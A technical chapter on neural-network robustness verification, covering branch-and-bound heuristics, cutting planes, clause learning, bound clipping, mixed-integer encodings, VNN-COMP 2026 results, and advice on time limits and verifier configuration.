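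### Choosing the neuron to split

Splitting a neuron helps most if its relaxation lowers the bound a lot. When an unstable neuron has a negative coefficient A, CROWN uses the upper line, which lies above the ReLU by up to −ul/(u − l). BaBSR, the verifier based on linear programs in the earlier timings, ranks neurons by a score built around this gap. Zhou and colleagues use it in this form:

score = max(0, −A) × (−ul)/(u − l).

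In the two-neuron example, both neurons have A = −1 and limits of −2 and 2, so each scores 1. A neuron with the same coefficient but limits of −0.1 and 2 would score 0.095. A neuron with a positive coefficient scores zero because its upper line is not used in the bound. The backward pass has already produced every number in the formula, so computing the score takes almost no time.

The score considers only the neuron's own relaxation and ignores how the split constraint affects the rest of the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, therefore uses a score of this kind only to pick a few candidate neurons. It then computes quick bounds for both children of each candidate and splits the neuron whose weaker child has the highest bound. Testing three candidates takes six extra backward passes. β-CROWN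 makes 40 passes to optimise the two final children with 20 steps each, so the test adds at most about 15% to the computation.

FSB is the better rule in the earlier β-CROWN timings, where it halved the number of timeouts on Base.

### The order of exploration

The order in which a verifier explores subproblems matters mainly when a property is false, because a good order can lead to a counterexample early. Zhang and colleagues built the verifier Oliva around this idea. For each subproblem with a negative lower bound b, it computes

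λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × b/b_min,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, b_min is the lowest bound, and λ is 0.5. A low bound suggests a counterexample. Depth counts because a deeper subproblem has fewer relaxed neurons, so a negative bound is less likely to be a false alarm. In practice depth hardly matters: on Base, with 3,172 ReLUs, ten more splits raise the score by less than 0.002. Oliva therefore mostly follows the lowest bound, as some GPU verifiers already did in 2021.

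The greedy version starts at the root and always moves to the child with the higher score. A second version, based on simulated annealing, sometimes picks a child at random, and does so less often as the search goes on. This lets the search explore branches that look unpromising at first.

Zhang and colleagues tested 690 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They chose the radius for each image so that the baseline, an ordinary search in first-come order, had to split at least once. The table shows how many properties each tool proved or refuted.

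| Network (ReLUs) | Properties | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (512) | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, fully connected (1,024) | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, Base (3,172) | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide (6,244) | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep (6,756) | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |

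On the three CIFAR-10 networks, greedy Oliva settled 377 properties and the baseline settled 115. Both use the same bounding method and branching rule, so the difference comes from the order in which they process subproblems. The median speed-up was 6.9× on Base but only about 1.1× on the MNIST networks. Ranking the subproblems adds almost no computation to each one.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative, because all tools ran on a machine with eight CPU cores and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also report that Oliva gains most on properties that turn out to be false, but refuting these does not raise verified accuracy.

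### Constraints over several neurons

A joint constraint, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 in the two-neuron example, can make splits unnecessary. MN-BaB (Ferrari et al., 2022) computes such constraints for small groups of neurons and uses them throughout the branch-and-bound search.

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB's tighter bounds did not make up for the extra computation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* lists results for 200 images at radius 2/255. On CNN-A-Mix, MN-BaB proved 70 images safe, averaging 140 seconds each with a 600-second limit. β-CROWN proved 85 safe, averaging 5 seconds each with a 200-second limit. The runs used different machines, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

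Another source of joint constraints is mixed-integer programming, the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues. A mixed-integer program has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets an indicator p, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·p, h ≤ z − l(1 − p).

These constraints force h to equal ReLU(z) when p is 0 or 1, but allow the whole triangle of the usual relaxation when p can take any value from 0 to 1. At the input (1, 0) in the example, the false solution h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 has p₁ = p₂ = 0.75.

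A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes such fractional solutions but keeps every solution with whole-number indicators. GCP-CROWN, also from 2022, takes cuts from the commercial solver CPLEX and adds them to the backward pass on the GPU. Each cut gets a multiplier, much as each split does in β-CROWN. CPLEX runs in parallel on the CPU. Starting it and collecting its cuts adds a few seconds per problem.

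### Cuts from subproblems already proved

BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved a subproblem in which the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive. The cut is

(sum of p_i over P) − (sum of p_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. For any image in the proved subproblem, every indicator in P is 1 and every indicator in N is 0, so the left side equals |P| and the cut excludes the image. For any other image, at least one neuron has the opposite state, which lowers the left side by at least 1, so the cut keeps the image. It thus removes only images that the verifier has already proved safe, and no counterexample can be among them.

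In the two-neuron example, the verifier adds the cut p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 after proving the case with both neurons active. Combined with the relaxation's constraints h₁ ≤ 2p₁ and h₂ ≤ 2p₂, the cut gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The verifier can then show, without splitting further, that the margin of every remaining image is at least 0.5.

In an ordinary search, however, this cut comes too late to help. Once the verifier has proved the case with both neurons active, the only case left has h₁ active and h₂ inactive, so p₁ + p₂ is already 1 and the cut is satisfied. The same happens in any tree, because the paths to two different leaves split at some neuron that is active in one and inactive in the other. A cut from one leaf therefore always holds in the other.

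BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts. Suppose it has proved a subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 active and neuron 2 inactive, which gives the cut p₁ − p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. If the bound stays positive without the split on neuron 3, the cut becomes p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0. The shorter cut excludes more cases and can help in branches where neuron 3 is inactive. To choose which splits to drop, BICCOS records how much each one raised the bound. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier, drops the others that raised the bound least, and recomputes the bound to check that the proof still holds.

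The order of exploration now matters even for true properties. BICCOS starts with the subproblems closest to the root, because they have the fewest splits and give the shortest cuts. It can also grow several trees with different first splits for a few rounds, share the cuts among them, and then continue with only one.

Shortening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems, or 0.3 to 2 milliseconds per subproblem if there are 10,000 subproblems. The search with several trees adds 2 to 10 seconds, which can be most of the total time on an easy image.

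On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN needed an average of 63,810 subproblems for the hard images that it proved robust by search, while BICCOS needed 18,614 with about 169 cuts. On CNN-A-Mix-4, β-CROWN averaged 1,566 subproblems and BICCOS averaged 26,609. Each average covers only the images that the method proved robust, and BICCOS proved more of them, so the extra images may have been the hardest.

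### Conflict clauses in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT records what it has proved as logical clauses. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) adapts this method from SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. NeuralSAT assigns each neuron a state, active or inactive, and uses bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it identifies the assignments that caused the conflict and stores a clause that forbids this combination.

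In the two-neuron example, the clause for the case with both neurons active is "h₁ is inactive or h₂ is inactive". If the search later fixes h₁ as active, the clause forces h₂ to be inactive, so NeuralSAT does not have to bound the case with both active again. The BICCOS cut p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 expresses the same condition as an inequality. A clause takes effect only when all but one of its neurons are fixed, whereas a cut can tighten the bound before the verifier splits any of its neurons.

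Like cuts, learned clauses are of limited use in the search tree that produced them, so NeuralSAT restarts when it stops making progress, discarding its assignments but keeping its clauses. Clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems it verified by 53% on one difficult benchmark.

Looking up a clause takes little time, but NeuralSAT also calls a linear-programming solver to check whether the current constraints contradict each other. In CPU tests by Zhang and colleagues, NeuralSAT settled 153 of 178 MNIST properties and 190 of 512 CIFAR-10 properties, while α,β-CROWN settled 131 and 176. The tools also differ in other ways, so clause learning may not account for the whole gain.

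### Clip-and-Verify: tightening limits with existing constraints

Clip-and-Verify updates the limits of neurons that the verifier has not split, which β-CROWN leaves unchanged. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two neurons whose inputs are

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The property is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0. Before any split, z₂ has limits of −13 and 5.

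In the child with z₁ ≤ 0, the output is −ReLU(z₂). β-CROWN accounts for the constraint z₁ ≤ 0 by using the best multiplier, but the upper line for the second neuron still runs from −13 to 5. The resulting bound is −2.8, so the verifier would have to split again.

Clip-and-Verify uses the constraint to shrink the box. The condition z₁ ≤ 0 means 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at most 1. In the smaller box, z₂ is at most −2.7, so the second neuron is stably inactive. The output is exactly 0, which proves the property for this child.

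Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their second method, complete clipping, leaves the box unchanged and uses the multiplier search described earlier to compute each neuron's limits subject to the constraint. In this example, it gives the exact limit, z₂ ≤ −3. The constraints come from the linear functions stored after the first backward pass, so they require little extra computation.

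Relaxed clipping works best when the network has few inputs. On a CIFAR-10 image, a constraint rules out part of one pixel value's range only if no choice of the other 3,071 values can satisfy it there, which should be rare. Zhou and colleagues therefore rely on complete clipping for verifiers that split neurons. They apply it only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores in each layer, because refining every neuron takes too long.

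On CNN-A-Mix, refining the top 20 neurons per layer left 4,462 subproblems per proved image, and the mean time was 4.24 seconds. Refining all neurons left only 1,882 subproblems but raised the mean time to 8.23 seconds, and one more image timed out. According to the paper's text, refining only the selected neurons saves up to 19% of the time compared with no clipping, but the paper's table shows no saving on this network.

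### Gains and costs on the same hardware

Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and their own method on an RTX 5090 for up to 200 seconds per image. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 200 images each method proved safe, with the upper limit in the last column.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
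|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 142 | 143 | 152 | 148 | 152 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 97 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 84 | 95 | 96 | 86 | 96 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 94 | 99 | 102 | 98 | 103 | 130 |

Cuts account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10. Adding clipping to BICCOS proves at most one more image robust on these networks. Only one image remains undecided on the MNIST network, but 27 remain on CNN-B-Adv.

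Differences of a few images may not be reliable. The BICCOS paper reports proving 109 images robust on CNN-B-Adv, seven more than in this rerun, with the same time limit but on an H100 with 96 GB of memory. The full version of BICCOS also used cuts from CPLEX.

The next table compares the time and number of subproblems on CNN-A-Mix. The last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of subproblems, so it also includes start-up time.

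| Method | Mean time per proved image | Subproblems per proved image | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 4.00 s | 6,109 | 0.65 ms |
| GCP-CROWN | 10.49 s | 17,610 | 0.60 ms |
| BICCOS | 9.00 s | 8,015 | 1.12 ms |
| Clipping with β-CROWN | 4.24 s | 4,462 | 0.95 ms |
| Clipping with BICCOS | 7.45 s | 4,190 | 1.78 ms |

The averages for GCP-CROWN and BICCOS include harder images that β-CROWN never proved, so their higher averages do not mean that cuts slow down the search. The fairest comparisons are between methods that proved the same number of images. BICCOS proved 96 images both with and without clipping. Clipping reduced its subproblems by 48% but its time by only 17%, because each subproblem took longer.

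Clipping saved more time on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, where β-CROWN proved 91 images robust with or without it. The number of subproblems fell by 92%, from 12,621 to 1,037, and the mean time fell by 74%, from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. On a residual CIFAR-10 network from the competition, clipping raised the number of proved properties from 60 to 63 out of 72 and reduced the mean time from 9.17 to 6.06 seconds. The 96% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from lsnc, the benchmark of neural controllers, not from image classifiers.

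### When mixed-integer programming still pays

Mixed-integer programming is still useful for hard properties of small networks. The competition benchmark oval22 contains 30 properties of Base, Wide and Deep. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, β-CROWN proved 20 of them, and BICCOS proved 22 with only its own cuts. GCP-CROWN proved 25 with cuts from the mixed-integer solver CPLEX, and the two kinds of cut together proved 26. On these networks, CPLEX's general-purpose cuts helped more than the cuts BICCOS inferred from the search.

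A verifier that passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver can compete on a small network. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, Venus2 proved 95 of 200 images and β-CROWN proved 91, although Venus2 took five times as long per proved image. On the MNIST version, at the much larger radius of 0.3, Venus2 proved only 71 images, while β-CROWN proved 142.

On larger networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 5 million to more than 30 million parameters, the CPLEX solver could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. BICCOS does not need the solver and raised the number of proved CIFAR-100 properties from 119 to 125.

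CNN-7 is in the same size range, with 17 million weights on CIFAR-10. But certified training can keep the mixed-integer program manageable by making more neurons stable, because stable neurons need no binary variable. This is why Tjeng and colleagues could verify a network with 107,496 units.

Some unstable neurons do not need an indicator either. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) rewrite ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and check whether each |z| has a positive or negative coefficient in the margin. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has a positive weight, minimising the margin pushes its output down to the larger of 0 and z, which is the ReLU. Only neurons with negative weights need an indicator. If half the weights are negative, a last layer with 40 unstable neurons has 2^20 activation patterns to consider instead of 2^40. In the two-neuron example, both weights are negative, so both neurons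 still need indicators for the lower bound.

The saving applies only to the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the absolute values appear in the constraints, and SART includes a proof that no encoding can remove their indicators unless P = NP. The accompanying verifier, LayerABS, works around this by treating each hidden layer in turn as the last one. It uses about half the usual indicators to compute tight limits for the neurons in the next layer, and these limits can make later neurons stable.

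In the best cases, LayerABS reduced verification time by 58% compared with the solver-based MIPVerify and by 67% compared with β-CROWN. It suits small networks, because finding exact limits can require solving two mixed-integer programs for every unstable neuron. On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 has more than 164,000 neurons after its first layer, so if only 1% of them were unstable, LayerABS might have to solve more than 3,000 programs for a single image.

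## Choosing a verifier, its settings and its time limit

Most of the 10,000 images in a test set don't need the constraints and clauses described in the previous section. Simple bounds prove many safe, attacks find counterexamples for others, and only the rest need branch and bound. Verifying a whole test set therefore takes less time if the fastest methods run first and the slower ones run only on images that are still undecided.

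### Screening the test set

| Stage | Cost per image | Images it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the unaltered image | one forward pass | misclassified images, which cannot count toward verified accuracy |
| Attack with PGD | about 150 forward passes for 50 steps | images with a counterexample that is easy to find |
| IBP | about two forward passes | many images after certified training, almost none otherwise |
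| CROWN | milliseconds to minutes | images whose margins stay well above zero |
| α-CROWN | up to 100 rounds of CROWN | images that CROWN narrowly misses |
| Branch and bound | seconds, up to the time limit | part of the remainder |

The figure for PGD is based on the assumption that each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

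The order of the checks affects the total time but not the result. If the network had certified training, IBP should run before the attack, because it takes far less time and may prove most of the images safe. The attack can then skip those images without changing the adversarial accuracy, since no attack can succeed on them. Branch and bound only has to consider the rival classes whose margins still have a negative lower bound.

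The amount of branch and bound needed depends on the network and the radius. CROWN's bounds alone settled most images on the ordinarily trained MNIST networks at a radius of 8/255, but most proofs for the adversarially trained CNN-A-Adv at a radius of 0.3 needed branch and bound.

The last few images can take most of the running time. On the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues report at 2/255, the 658 timeouts of 1,000 seconds each add up to 183 hours.

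Complete verifiers usually run a similar sequence themselves, but a separate screening step can process many images in one batch and avoids starting the verifier for images that don't need it. In the competition, α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start, which would add up to almost 16 hours if it were restarted for each of 10,000 images. A script that loads the network once avoids most of that time.

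### Rules and scores of VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition is the broadest current comparison of verifiers. In 2026, its organisers ran 13 tools on Amazon cloud machines that cost the same. Each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, one with 8 cores and a V100 GPU, or one with 32 cores and an A10G GPU. Ten tools used the A10G machine and three used the one without a GPU.

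The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which were supposed to total no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned none. There was no bonus for speed. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

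The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

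Small differences in score are weak evidence of which verifier is better for image classifiers, because the benchmarks also cover aircraft control, power grids and sentence classification. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the sentence classification benchmark but scored zero on it because of wrong answers. Without penalties for wrong answers, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

The scaling also makes each tool's score depend on the other tools' results. One benchmark contains 200 instances with small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and so received only 61.5 points. This shortfall accounts for more than two thirds of the points that α,β-CROWN missed in the whole track. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect.

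Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, was created by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slopes, with its own GPU search, which its developers describe as "maybe new". It matched or beat every other tool on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and had no wrong answers in the regular track. After two months of AI-assisted programming, it performed nearly as well as a verifier that a research group had developed over several years.

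GPUs have become more important in VNN-COMP. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the CPU machine (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). PyRAT still came third on that machine in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the top eight tools all used the A10G machine, although one of them, NNV, needs the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN won all three years, while NeuralSAT came eighth, second and fourth.

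### Results on image classifiers

Five of the benchmarks are especially relevant to convolutional classifiers or to MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- CIFAR-100 has two residual networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers.
- TinyImageNet has one residual network for larger images in 200 classes.
- CORA has nine fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each has seven layers of 250 neurons.
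- VGG16 is a network with 138 million parameters for full-sized photographs.
- Challenging Certified Training has six CNN-7 networks of two widths, four for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% | 17.5% |
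| CORA | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| VGG16 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 18.3% |

α,β-CROWN solved the most instances on four of these benchmarks, sharing first place on CORA, and was one instance behind Vibecheck on TinyImageNet. That makes it a sensible default for a convolutional ReLU network. NeuralSAT solved at least as many instances as PyRAT on all five, the reverse of their overall ranking.

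Licences may also affect the choice. NeuralSAT and Vibecheck use the commercial solver Gurobi, but α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research. The tool n2v is fully open source, but it proved none of the CIFAR-100 instances.

These percentages count refutations as well as proofs, so they are not verified accuracies. On CORA, 127 of the 152 instances that α,β-CROWN solved were refutations. The benchmark creators also selected instances for difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed all images that plain CROWN could prove safe and kept about 18% with known counterexamples. An 80% share therefore means that α,β-CROWN solved 80% of a set from which the easy proofs had been removed. The VGG16 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so even a 100% share would not show that the network is robust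 in the usual sense.

The selection was strictest for Challenging Certified Training. Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on the full test sets with a 1,000-second limit. For each of the six networks, he then drew two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Timeouts thus make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full test sets.

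The competition allowed an average of six minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances. Only 24 of the 60 came from the two easier groups, so at least 14 of those it solved had originally taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. The original runs used the standard configuration, while competition teams may adapt their settings to each benchmark. Different hardware may also have contributed.

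### What the search adds

Kaulen also wrote SuperSimple as a baseline for the competition. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the instance. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN therefore gives an idea of what branch and bound adds to the early screening stages.

In the regular track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the search is mainly needed for proofs. The search added little on CORA, where SuperSimple solved 147 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 152. SuperSimple also solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark is no longer useful for telling the best tools apart.

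SuperSimple proved no instances on CIFAR-100 or Challenging Certified Training, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 27 respectively. Not all of this gap is due to the search. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU and gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, which often needed more than 300 seconds on CIFAR-100 without a GPU. The CIFAR-100 limit was only 100 seconds, so SuperSimple may have run out of time before computing its bounds.

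A separate attack is worth running even if the verifier already includes one. SuperSimple's attack worked well, including on hard benchmarks. On Challenging Certified Training, it found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, while NeuralSAT found four. NeuralSAT also proved 16 instances, which can't overlap with the 11 that SuperSimple refuted, so running SuperSimple's attack first would have raised NeuralSAT's total from 20 to at least 27.

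### How tools perform without tuning

König compared eight complete verifiers at their default settings, because most people who verify their own network don't change them. The comparison covered 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from the literature, with 100 images per network and nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. The main radius was 0.012. Each run had a one-hour time limit. The CPU tools ran on a single core with 3 GB of memory, and the GPU tools ran on a GTX 1080 Ti. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year.

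The table gives results at radius 0.012 for the ReLU networks without max-pooling, which provide 2,500 instances per dataset. "Only this tool" means no other tool on the same type of hardware solved the instance. BaDNB is the GPU verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST, solved | MNIST, only this tool | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
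| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

No tool was best on both datasets. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but at least one of the other two GPU tools also solved each of those. BaDNB ranked last among the GPU tools on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10. Most of the solved CIFAR-10 instances were refutations, but the tools also complemented each other on proofs. Of the 102 instances that at least one GPU tool proved, BaDNB proved 86 and β-CROWN 61.

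König concludes that the state of the art consists of several complementary tools. Splitting the time limit equally between two of them can solve more instances than giving it all to one. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances with half an hour each, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with the full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 with the same split, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1% and 5% are small, but they required no extra computing time.

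The verifiers solve different instances partly because of software compatibility. BaDNB failed on many MNIST instances because it did not support the network or stopped with an unspecified error. Neurify did not accept three-dimensional input images, and most CPU tools failed on CIFAR-10 with errors rather than timeouts. Results also depended on the activation function. On 600 MNIST instances with tanh networks, VeriNet solved 556 and β-CROWN 319, while MN-BaB returned errors.

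König also analysed the 2022 competition, where developers had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. There, neither of the other two GPU verifiers solved an instance that β-CROWN and the remaining one both missed. He attributes the difference mainly to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks. Developers fixing compatibility errors in advance could also explain it. The CPU tool Marabou still solved 36 instances with convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved.

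The comparison predates recent versions of these tools, so its ranking may no longer hold. Its practical lesson is to try two or three tools on a small sample of images with your own network, at the radius you need, and to read the error messages, because the number of proofs alone doesn't show whether a tool crashed or timed out on every image. The ranking can also change with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou was far behind most CPU tools at small radii but competitive or better at large ones.

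### Setting a time limit

Verification finishes quickly for most images but would run for days on a few. On the Base network, for example, three timeouts accounted for most of β-CROWN's average time on the GPU.

König's results show that a long time limit can add few solved instances. He compared CPU and GPU tools at equal cost, using Amazon's prices of $0.0464 an hour for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine. This reduced the GPU tools' limit from 3,600 seconds per instance to about 77. With the shorter limit, β-CROWN solved 2,245 MNIST instances instead of 2,247, and 1,819 CIFAR-10 instances instead of 1,828. BaDNB's CIFAR-10 total fell more, from 2,332 to 2,217. A shorter limit can also lose more instances on networks where many proofs need a deep search.

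The number of subproblems can double with every level of the search, so it makes sense to compare time limits that differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of seconds. For example, if 1,000 images remain after screening, the verifier might settle 600 within 10 seconds, 760 within 100 seconds and 860 within 1,000 seconds.

| Limit | Settled | Undecided | Extra time over the previous limit | Extra time per newly settled image |
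|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 600 | 400 | | |
| 100 s | 760 | 240 | 6 to 10 hours | 135 to 225 s |
| 1,000 s | 860 | 140 | 35 to 60 hours | 1,260 to 2,160 s |

The extra time is a range because the newly settled images may finish early or late in the interval. The last step takes at least 35 hours and settles 100 images. If all of them are safe, verified accuracy on a 10,000-image test set rises by one percentage point. That gain matters for a comparison with a published record, but hardly for a check during development.

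Such figures for a real network can come from one pilot run of the verifier on 100 or 200 images, chosen at random from those the screening left undecided. If the pilot has a generous time limit and records how long each image takes, the times also show how many images the verifier would have decided under any shorter limit.

The full run can also proceed in stages, with a time limit of 10 seconds for every image, then 100 seconds for the undecided ones, and then 1,000 seconds for those still undecided. Even if the verifier starts from scratch each time, an image that goes through all three stages takes at most 1,110 seconds, 11% more than a single 1,000-second run. Most of the results are available early, and the run can stop once another stage no longer seems worthwhile.

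Readers need to know the hardware and what the limit covers to interpret a published time limit. Some experiments allow an hour per image and others an hour per rival class, which can add up to nine hours for one image.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

A run that times out adds nothing to verified accuracy, so stopping it early saves time at no loss. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to predict timeouts from features of the branch-and-bound instance, and stopped the verifier when the models predicted one. This reduced total running time by an average of 64%, while the number of certified instances stayed about the same.

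A wrong prediction can't produce a false proof. If the model stops a run that would have succeeded, the image counts as undecided, and verified accuracy comes out slightly too low. The time saved by stopping runs early can go toward a second attempt with a different tool or a longer limit.

The amount of time that can be saved depends on how much of the total time is spent on runs that time out. For β-CROWN on Base, this share was more than 90%. Little time can be saved on a network where nearly every run finishes within seconds.

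Without a trained model, the progress of the lower bound gives a rough indication of whether a proof is near. If the lowest bound among the open subproblems has risen from −0.5 to −0.02 after 100 seconds, the verifier may be close to a proof. If the bound has only moved from −3.0 to −2.9 and the number of open subproblems keeps doubling, ten times as much time is unlikely to be enough. This is only a rule of thumb, because the bound can rise most slowly as it nears zero.

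### Choosing the settings

König notes that most verifiers have dozens of settings, and that adjusting them takes expertise and computing time. For α,β-CROWN, the first setting to adjust is the batch size, and the second is the source of the cutting planes. Cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver suit networks with a few thousand ReLUs, and those from BICCOS suit adversarially trained networks that are too large for the solver.

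An automatic configurator can replace much of this trial and error. It runs the verifier with many combinations of settings on a sample of instances, discards poor combinations early and tries variations of the best. Kaulen and Hoos presented such work for α,β-CROWN in July 2026, and Ladner and colleagues cite it as evidence of how complex the leading verifiers have become to configure. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, entered it in the competition without any tuning.

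Tuning a verifier's settings is only useful if it saves more time than it takes. Testing 50 combinations of settings on 50 images each, with a limit of 100 seconds per image, can take up to 69 hours. That may be worthwhile for six networks with 10,000 images each, but not for one network with 200 undecided images.

A verifier's settings can be tuned on the same images it will later be run on, because a sound proof is valid whatever settings produced it. Tuning a classifier on its test set, by contrast, would inflate its measured accuracy. When two verifiers are compared, however, both should be tuned with the same effort and on images not used in the comparison, or the measured speeds will favour the one that was tuned more.

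## Training a network that can be verified

If a network is too hard to verify, no choice of tool, settings or time limit helps much. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained eight CNN-7 networks on adversarial examples only, using two training methods at both standard radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then ran the complete verifier MN-BaB on the first ten test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it proved no image safe on any network. Yet the MNIST network trained with PGD for radius 0.1 had an adversarial accuracy of 98.97%, so most of the images were probably safe on that network.

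Ten images are a small sample, and a network with a true verified accuracy of 26% would fail on all ten about one time in twenty. But eight such results in a row leave little doubt that verified accuracy was very low.

### Why ordinary training defeats verifiers

Ordinary training does not penalize neurons for switching between active and inactive within the box around an image, so many neurons are unstable. The resulting loose bounds make more neurons in later layers look unstable.

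Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on an MNIST network with three hidden layers at radius 0.1. An exact verifier found an average of 61, 185 and 32 unstable neurons in the three layers. Plain interval bounds gave 61, 188 and 70, matching the exact count in the first layer but more than doubling it in the third.

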